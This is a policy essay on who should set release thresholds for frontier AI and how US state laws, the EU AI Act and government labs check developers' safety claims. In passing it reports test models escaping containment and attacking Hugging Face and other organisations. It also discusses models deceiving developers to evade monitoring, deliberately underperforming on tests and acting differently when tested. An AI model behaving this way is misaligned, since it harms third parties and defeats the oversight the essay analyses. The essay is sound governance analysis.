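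Some writers reject Dahl's conclusion. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues that governing requires virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and questions whether universal suffrage is morally valid. Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, opposes a related proposal to give better-qualified people extra votes. He argues that people disagree about what makes someone competent, so whoever chooses the test favours one side. Those with less power would then have good reason to think their interests counted for less.

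A security engineer, a nurse and an economist could each plausibly claim to be the best judge of acceptable risk from AI. A developer that appoints its own committee decides in advance whose judgement will count.

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann's doubts differently. He agreed that investigation is work for experts, but thought that they should use their skill to discover facts and make them known, not to set policy. Citizens need to be able to judge what test results mean for their common concerns, but they don't need to be able to run the tests. Most people can't tell whether a model has reached an expert's level in virology, but they can have a view on whether a better assistant is worth a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster.

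This also weakens the arguments from speed and secrecy. A legislature could set an acceptable level of risk once, months before any particular model is ready, and officials could then apply it quickly. The figure would contain no instructions for making a weapon.

However, not everyone who would suffer from a mistake gets a vote. The article *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would also harm people in other countries, who have no vote on it. The same is true of an AI model. A pathogen designed with an American model could kill people in Kenya or Brazil, and the US Congress does not answer to them.

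### Ends for the public, means for the experts

The obvious compromise is to let the public choose the goals and experts choose how to reach them. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Values Only Voting* (2017) quotes Christiano's version, in which citizens define the aims of society and legislators devise the means. Christiano argues that direct democracy gives everyone an equal share of control but works badly because it uses so little specialised knowledge, and that under representative government even the people with the smallest share can end up with more control over their society than direct democracy would give them.

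The compromise runs into trouble with AI releases because few voters would object to the broad goal of preventing catastrophes while keeping the benefits of AI. People start to disagree only when someone turns that goal into a number, and by then the task looks technical enough to hand to experts. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. Its definition sets a goal that hardly anyone could oppose and leaves for later the decisions that change the outcome, such as what value to place on a life and which alternative to compare with release.

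Goals also depend on what is achievable. Many people would want to wait an extra month for work on safeguards that would cut a risk by half, but they might not if it would cut the risk by only 1 percent. Citizens can't choose a sensible limit until experts tell them what meeting different limits would require, so the two groups need to consult each other repeatedly.

A better division of responsibility would let elected bodies make the choices that change the result. Congress could set the value of a life for these calculations, a maximum probability of catastrophe that applies whatever the benefits, and the level of confidence that testers must reach. Verifiers could then report an estimated range for the probability of catastrophe, along with the break-even probability at several values of a life, so legislators could see whether the result depended on a contested assumption. In the example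 above, the report would show that the model passes at $10 million per life and fails at $20 million.

Experts would still make some value judgements, including which attack scenarios to study and how to combine conflicting results. Rudner thought scientists could become more objective by stating exactly which value judgements they had made and which others they could have made. A model report could realistically meet that standard, and a legislator could use its list of judgements to question the people who wrote it.

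### Citizens' panels and company consultations

Another way to bring in public values is to ask a group of citizens for recommendations. Organisers choose people by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population, and give them time to hear from experts and discuss the subject first.

Several AI companies have experimented with public input. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to judge these experiments by how much power the company gives up. They modelled their six Democracy Levels on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. Two of the team worked at Meta, whose own experiments they discuss. Their example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the levels fit a release threshold too:

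| Level | What it would mean for a release threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company sets the threshold alone. |
| 1 | A public panel gives advice, which the company can use as it likes. |
| 2 | The panel writes the threshold, and the company must adopt it unless it uses an agreed procedure to change or veto it. |
| 3 | The panel's threshold is binding and the company cannot veto it. |
| 4 | A set event, such as a model reaching a new level of ability, automatically starts a binding process. |
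| 5 | The public system also decides when and how these processes happen. |

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot to follow. Anthropic edited the principles, trained a research model on them, and later used one of the principles in training a model that it released. Ovadya and colleagues describe this as arguably a move from Level 0 to Level 1. It would have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing, accepting and rejecting the public's principles.

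They also put Meta's Community Forums on AI at Level 1. The forums aim to be representative, but their results only inform the company's policies and products. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 for its decisions on individual social media posts because they are binding, though Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams in 2023 to test ways of finding out how the public wanted AI to behave. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, describes the results as purely advisory and disconnected from OpenAI's decisions about what to release.

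None of these consultations was binding on a decision to release a model. They mostly asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether the company should release it. The quality of the answers was also uneven. The Odyssean Institute points out that participants in Anthropic's project proposed principles such as "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for not giving people enough background. Participants with so little background would have struggled to answer a question about pathogen thresholds.

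Ovadya and colleagues suggest that the safety thresholds a model must meet before release could plausibly be decided democratically. They think the moral case for this is strongest when a decision burdens other people, those people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of consulting them. Catastrophic risk fits these conditions well, since an attack made possible by a chatbot could kill people who have never used one. They also warn against giving binding power to a poor process, because a company could then be stuck with a badly made decision.

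The Odyssean Institute thinks that consultations without real authority risk becoming symbolic, and compares OpenAI's programme to market research. It also quotes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who considers more public participation expensive and the wrong response. He would rather make government agencies and executive bodies more democratic.

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries about majorities imposing their tastes, as could happen if a town that is 80% Catholic voted on whether its Muslim residents may build a mosque. He thinks some opponents of AI act as if the wishes of people who use and like chatbots didn't count. He also thinks models with values chosen by popular vote would be much more conservative than many supporters of "democratic AI" expect.

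Masley's objection has some force against the FRONTIER Act's calculation. If most people on a panel disliked chatbots, they might put the benefits close to zero and reject every model, whatever its users wanted. But he accepts public control over catastrophic risks, as he does over whether a neighbour can own nuclear weapons. A limit on the probability of mass death avoids most of what he fears, because people can use any AI within that limit for whatever they like.

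A company might also break a promise to share power. Masley quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about an outside ethics board that Google set up. Its nine members had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company showed them. When campaigners objected to one member's conservative views, others resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. Suleyman said Google's parent company then lost interest in a plan to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure.

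Ovadya and colleagues defend company-run processes against the view that governments should regulate instead, arguing that companies know more about their models, can act faster than legislators, and operate across borders. These are good reasons for a developer to consult people before it writes a threshold. They don't explain why a developer would accept a result that made it give up a major release, unless a law or contract made the result binding.

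A binding panel would have its own legitimacy problem, because voters cannot remove people chosen by lot. Pamuk faced this problem when she proposed reviving the science court, in which experts argue over a disputed scientific question in front of citizens. The idea dates from the 1960s, according to Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). She explained in Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) that she made the court advisory because she did not want a randomly chosen group to take power from the wider public, and she accepted that it might have less influence as a result.

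Pamuk also argues that people who will bear the risks of dangerous research must have a say in it, and that the public should be able to withdraw funding from the riskiest projects. Withdrawing funding works for research that taxpayers pay for, but frontier developers raise most of their money from investors and customers, so the public would need a law to get the same control. A panel could help legislators write one by hearing the evidence in detail and recommending an upper limit on risk. The legislature could then debate and vote on the figure, so that voters would know whom to hold responsible for it.

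## What regulators receive and how they check it

If a legislature set a limit on catastrophic risk, officials would still have to find out whether each new model stayed within it. State officials in the US depend mostly on documents that developers write about their own models. The European Commission gets fuller documents and, since 2 August 2026, can also demand access to a model and test it. As of early December, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond sending written questions.

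### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share so much wording that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a single template. The table compares their final texts, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly.

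| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework; model report by release day | Same, but the framework must describe its subjects "in detail" | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report each year |
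| What large developers send the state | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, about every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a disclosure statement every year and the redacted audit report |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe there was an incident | Same as New York |
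| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | Same | Same, including in the audit report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |

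The model report is the main document officials have about a new release, and they may first see it on release day. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the part outside evaluators played and any other steps the developer took to follow its framework. The developer doesn't have to state how many times it ran each test, how long the model had to work or which version staff tested. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which makes companies easier to compare but doesn't add detail.

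Smaller developers that train a frontier model must publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents. But the penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, so a company with revenue below $500 million could ignore the duties without risking a fine under these clauses.

The penalties are small relative to large companies' revenue. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would pay at most 0.005% of it for a first violation. Damage to its reputation could hurt it much more.

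### Which incidents reach the state

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

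Many serious failures fall outside this list. *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 an agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 was already in force, but because no injury came to light, OpenAI would probably have had to tell California only if the agent had deceived the company as described in the fourth definition. Escaping from a test environment might count, but the developer decides first whether it does.

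The deadlines also start at different points. Suppose engineers find strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirm it on 20 March. The report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois, but by 4 April in California if the developer treats the confirmation as its discovery.

An incident report can be brief. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither asks for the logs that would let officials reconstruct what the model did, although New York's new office can consider requiring more information after an incident.

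A federal reporting rule could reduce the information California receives. If the Office of Emergency Services accepts a federal rule as equivalent, a developer can comply with that rule instead, even if it doesn't require any reports to the state. New York has a similar option but still requires a copy of each report. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

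### Who decides what to black out

In all three states the developer decides what to redact, gives its reasons and keeps the full text for five years.

None of the three laws gives officials a general right to read that full text. An attorney general who sued a developer could presumably ask a court for it, but would first need enough evidence to bring a case.

Redactions that keep weapons details from the public are harder to justify when the reader is a state official. The states already exempt incident reports from public records requests, so they could probably protect an unredacted model report the same way.

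### Following a framework and having a good one

A regulator can check whether a developer did what its safety framework promised (a compliance check) and whether those promises are good enough to keep the risk acceptable (an adequacy check).

Suppose a framework requires extra filters for any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a weapons task, and a new model succeeds in 12%. An official checking compliance would confirm that staff ran the test, that the result was 12% and that the framework therefore didn't require the filters. To judge whether the framework is adequate, the official would have to ask why the limit was 20%, whether the task resembled a real attack and whether the model had enough time and the right tools. If the limit should have been 5%, the model needed the filters even though the developer complied with the framework.

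The state laws mainly check compliance:

- **California** requires a large developer to follow its own framework and can penalise it for failing to. The framework must explain how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, so the developer judges adequacy itself.
- **New York** does the same, but also lets its new office write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably demand fuller test results. The law doesn't clearly let it set a stricter threshold.
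- **Illinois** adds an independent auditor, who checks whether the developer met its legal duties and assesses its internal controls.

The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that called a model safe when its own tests clearly showed otherwise could be liable even if it had followed its framework. But a company that reasonably and sincerely relied on a weak test would be protected.

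In California and Illinois, employees who manage the risk of critical incidents can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, whether or not their employer has broken the law. The attorney general would still need to find a violation before seeking a penalty. New York's amended act has no equivalent section on employee reports.

Punishing companies for breaking their own promises can also discourage them from making clear ones. If one developer promises to pause when a model passes 20%, another says it "may consider" pausing, and both continue at 25%, only the first has clearly broken its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies already use the vaguer wording. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" could help if officials enforce it.

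A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June that would have failed the old threshold, and publish the change on 1 July. The model report might reveal the change, but the law doesn't require the developer to publish the new framework before the release.

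One reason to start with compliance is that officials can check it without settling scientific disputes. Publishing frameworks also lets outsiders compare them. Agencies in New York and Illinois must also produce yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively, with any changes they recommend to the law. If officials find that every developer complies with its framework but the frameworks don't protect the public, they can tell legislators.

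### One model's file in the European Union

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which it calls systemic risks. It isn't enough for a developer to follow its own framework if the framework leaves those risks too high.

European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A company preparing to sell such a model in Europe then has two weeks to notify the Commission.

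It can then follow the Code of Practice to show that it complies with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that have signed. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

The company writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, explain which levels are acceptable and leave a safety margin. The company proposes the levels, but the AI Office can question them.

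**Outside evaluators.** Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, qualified evaluators independent of the company must also test the model, with two exemptions. The company doesn't need them for a particular risk if it can show that the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early enough and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it sets its safety margin.

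Both exemptions depend on the company's own evidence. A model has to be tested before anyone can decide that it is as safe as the last one, and the company does that testing. If few qualified evaluators exist, many developers could truthfully say that they had looked for one and failed to find one.

A company must normally give the AI Office its full model report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

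In the report, the company has to justify the release by explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are, what could make the justification invalid and how it made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed. An official who read such a report for GPT-6 Astra could ask what OpenAI meant by safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. Voters couldn't follow that exchange, because the Code only requires companies to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

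**Incidents.** The Code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A cyberattack by an escaped model can therefore be reportable even if nobody is hurt, whereas most of the state definitions would not cover it.

### When the file is not enough

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and for any further information it needs to check compliance. Officials may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline.

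If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out what kinds of access it can demand:

- the programming interface that customers use;
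- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that runs the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it;
- any level of access that the developer's own staff have.

Testers can learn much more about a model if they have access to its weights. If they can only use the public version, a filter might block dangerous help, and they would learn about the filter but little about the model. With staff-level access, they could try a version without the usual refusals, as OpenAI did for some of Astra's biology tests.

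The Commission can also make a developer turn off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise, the developer could find out which tasks officials used and prepare its next model for them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk and, in the most severe cases, to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

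Under Article 101, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can be fined for breaking its duties, ignoring a demand for corrective measures, refusing access to a model, or giving incomplete or misleading information.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can also ask to see the Commission's file. These steps protect the developer from a hasty decision, but they mean a fine will usually come long after the release that led to it.

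### Who reads the files

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can alert the office to a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU, and can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on the panel's behalf. Its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

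The panel's size is a poor measure of the office's capacity, because panel members advise the office and don't review every developer's file. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. If 160 people divided their time equally among 30 companies, each company would get about five.

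None of the three state laws sets a minimum number of staff. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which gives the agencies funding that doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. California's law has no such charge.

The AI Office has also tried to get information from people other than developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. He also reports that the office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

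### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler gives this date, while Mondaq gives 29 August. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the requests to AI developers had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend.

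The Commission sent requests about safety to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking how they stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. It sent requests about copyright to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

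The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests, but did not name them. Euractiv and Mondaq give that number for the copyright requests alone, so it is unclear how many companies got safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers got no request because officials had already been in close contact with them.

The document was titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, companies are legally required to answer, but if one doesn't, the Commission's next step is to send another request, after which it can impose a fine. A request doesn't pause a release. OpenAI gave its first customers access to GPT-6 Astra ten days after the letters went out.

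In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies voluntarily supplied to be insufficient. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She acknowledged that such warnings might be partly marketing.

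Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

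Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from early December, reports that the Commission asked about the incidents in October. Anonymous sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. More than three months after the first letters, the Commission had announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine.

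The case is also politically sensitive. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings could add to that dispute.

### The exemption for research and testing

The incidents raise a legal problem as well as a technical one. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. Without the exemption, a researcher training a small experimental model might need to complete the paperwork required for a commercial product. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

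Unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during testing, and ECO reports that they generated more than 700 agents for the attack. Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The companies had intended to keep the tests contained, but the models caused real damage.

Whether the Act applies depends on when testing ends. If testing lasts until the company decides to release the model, the exemption could cover the whole attack. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

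That reading lets the Commission respond to an escape but does less to prevent one. If the duties start only when the model gets out, the company had no earlier duty under the Act to assess whether the test environment was strong enough. A regulator could demand an incident report and changes afterwards, but would have trouble penalising the poor preparation that allowed the escape.

The Commission made the broader argument to MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. The Act's introductory text gives this some support, since it treats internal use as outside the market only if the use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights in the EU. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

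The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this approach did not give enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption covered models that break out and enter the market on their own. He argued that the risk appears when the technology becomes available, before any public launch.

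Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejected the idea that the Act leaves a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, thought the Act was not enough for frontier models, especially on cybersecurity. Arab48 reported that Virkkunen has defended the Act, saying its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

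A company that accidentally lets a model attack a stranger can hardly claim that the stranger took part in its research. But companies also need to know beforehand which experiments carry legal duties, and they can't if officials apply an unwritten standard after an accident. The Commission could settle much of this by publishing its interpretation of the Act, for example by stating that any test of a model that could attack outside systems must meet the Act's security duties from the start.

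The American state laws define catastrophic risk to include risks from developing and using a model as well as from releasing it, and they require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. These laws therefore cover the testing phase more clearly than EU law does, but they define an incident so narrowly that regulators might still not receive a report when a test goes wrong.

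### What a developer's test record can reveal

A careful reviewer can find many problems in a developer's own records. The report may omit a test that the developer promised in its framework. A score above the threshold without the promised safeguards is a breach. If a new model does much worse than its predecessor on one dangerous task but better on everything else, the reviewer should ask why, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

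The reviewer can also check whether the conclusions follow from the numbers, for example whether the developer has treated a short run of failures as proof that the model can't do the task.

Regulators find it much harder to notice what the developer left out. Suppose a model's true success rate on a dangerous task is 20%, and the framework requires extra safeguards above 15%. In a single, honestly run test of 20 attempts, the model has about a 21% chance of succeeding no more than twice, which gives a score of 10% or less that looks comfortably safe.

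Now suppose staff run the same test five times, perhaps because they keep adjusting the software, and report only the lowest score. The chance that the reported score is 10% or less is 1 − 0.79^5, or about 69%. The reported run would be genuine and its records would be in order, so a reviewer who saw nothing else would have no reason to object.

The staff might do this without meaning to mislead anyone, if they believed that the earlier runs had a bug and the last one was right. A complete log of the five runs would let a reviewer see that the model had succeeded in about 20 of 100 attempts and ask why the staff left out four of the runs. The state laws require only summaries of the assessments and their results, so officials would not automatically get that log.

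Retesting the model can catch the problem without the log. If independent testers gave the same model 100 new attempts, the chance of a score of 10% or less would be under 1%. The Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 is useful because it allows this check, provided the Commission tests the same version of the model and sets up the task at least as well as the developer did.

A table of results would not have revealed the variable name that helped some versions of Astra on a biology test. To find that kind of mistake, a reviewer needs the model's full answers and the software that ran the test, as well as the scores.

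No record will show problems that nobody thought to test for, or dangerous abilities that appear only with better tools than the testers had. The record will also mislead if the model recognised the tests and behaved differently in them.

Developers also sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing, according to Virkkunen (quoted in ECO). A developer that hasn't noticed an escape can't report it, and the AI Office can't find it by reading the developer's files. Reports from victims would help, since Hugging Face had reason to notice the attack whether or not OpenAI did.

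## Government laboratories that test models

A government can also test a model itself. The government's testers need the model, enough computing power to run it, and tasks that the developer hasn't seen.

The European Commission has the legal power to test models but has not publicly used it. Government laboratories in the United States and the United Kingdom test models regularly, but they rely on companies to hand the models over voluntarily.

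### What American companies hand over

The American laboratory is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its current official name, which uses the president's preferred term for AI, in autumn 2026.

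CAISI gets models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024 and promised access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated terms, according to a spokesperson in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Tom's Hardware described these five companies as all the major American frontier developers, but they don't include Meta, which also trains frontier models.

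According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after their public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

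The findings go to the developer and to other parts of government. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at a dangerous task in the company's own tests and 30% in CAISI's. CAISI can tell the company, which might add safeguards, dispute the result or release the model anyway. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody at the companies or in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. If neither CAISI nor the company published the higher figure, legislators reading the company's model report would see only the 10% figure.

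Access to a model doesn't guarantee a good test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes made along the way.

### Executive Order 14409

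On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that set up a second testing process. The process covers only the ability to carry out cyberattacks, whereas CAISI also looks at biological and chemical weapons. The order put three agencies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

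The agencies had 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with classified benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
3. The NSA director decides whether the model has passed a classified threshold, after consulting White House and other security officials.
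4. If it has, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They could include companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix weaknesses that the model might exploit.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public does. If the partners got it three weeks before the public, officials could have started testing about seven weeks before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), but Trump rejected it because he thought it would hold back innovation.

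How much officials can learn in 30 days depends on how many attempts they can run. GPT-6 Astra's first successful browser attack took 29 hours. Testers could run 24 attempts of that length one after another in 30 days, and if all of them failed, they could rule out only success rates above about 12%. With ten copies of the model running at once, they could make about 240 attempts, and if all of those failed, the limit would fall to about 1.2%.

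Companies were told to submit models that were as close to launch-ready as possible, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Officials would then test nearly the same model that customers get, but they would find any problems late, when a delay costs the developer most.

The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or approval before release. It doesn't specify what happens if officials run out of time or disagree with the developer about a fix. The Brennan Center concludes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, but would risk legal and financial retaliation. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate export-control power against two Anthropic models, so developers had reason to take that risk seriously.

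The two processes differ in several ways:

| | CAISI's agreements | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| Who leads | Civilian scientists at the Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| When testing happens | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
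| Secrecy | Mostly unclassified, with classified testing possible | Classified benchmarks and threshold |
| Duty to publish results | None | None |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI still has a part in the new process, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

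The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed a threshold that the NSA helps to set. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. If officials set the threshold too high, a dangerous model would not count as covered, and nothing unusual would appear in the public record.

Fortune also reports that the agencies' framework covers only closed-source models, which people can use but not download, and only if they are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. A person familiar with an official briefing said that neither state of the art nor national-security risk was clearly defined. If the report is right, the review would not cover a developer that planned to publish a model's weights, even though nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

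### The halt on publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its results, including an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, attributes this account to unnamed sources.

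The story links the halt to growing concern about national security, especially after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could carry out cyberattacks. But the White House spokeswoman it quotes gave no reason for the halt. She said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

Critics of the halt argued that a civilian agency can share what it learns with the public and other researchers, and that security agencies probably won't. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. But the investor David Sacks and other White House advisers warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

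The halt was supposed to last until agencies had implemented the order. They finished the testing framework by early August, and Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. In November, AP reported that CAISI still wasn't publishing its research.

There has been at least one exception: NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the halt. This is not surprising, because the center's remit includes comparing American models with foreign rivals. But legislators deciding how to regulate OpenAI or Anthropic would learn more from an assessment of those companies' models.

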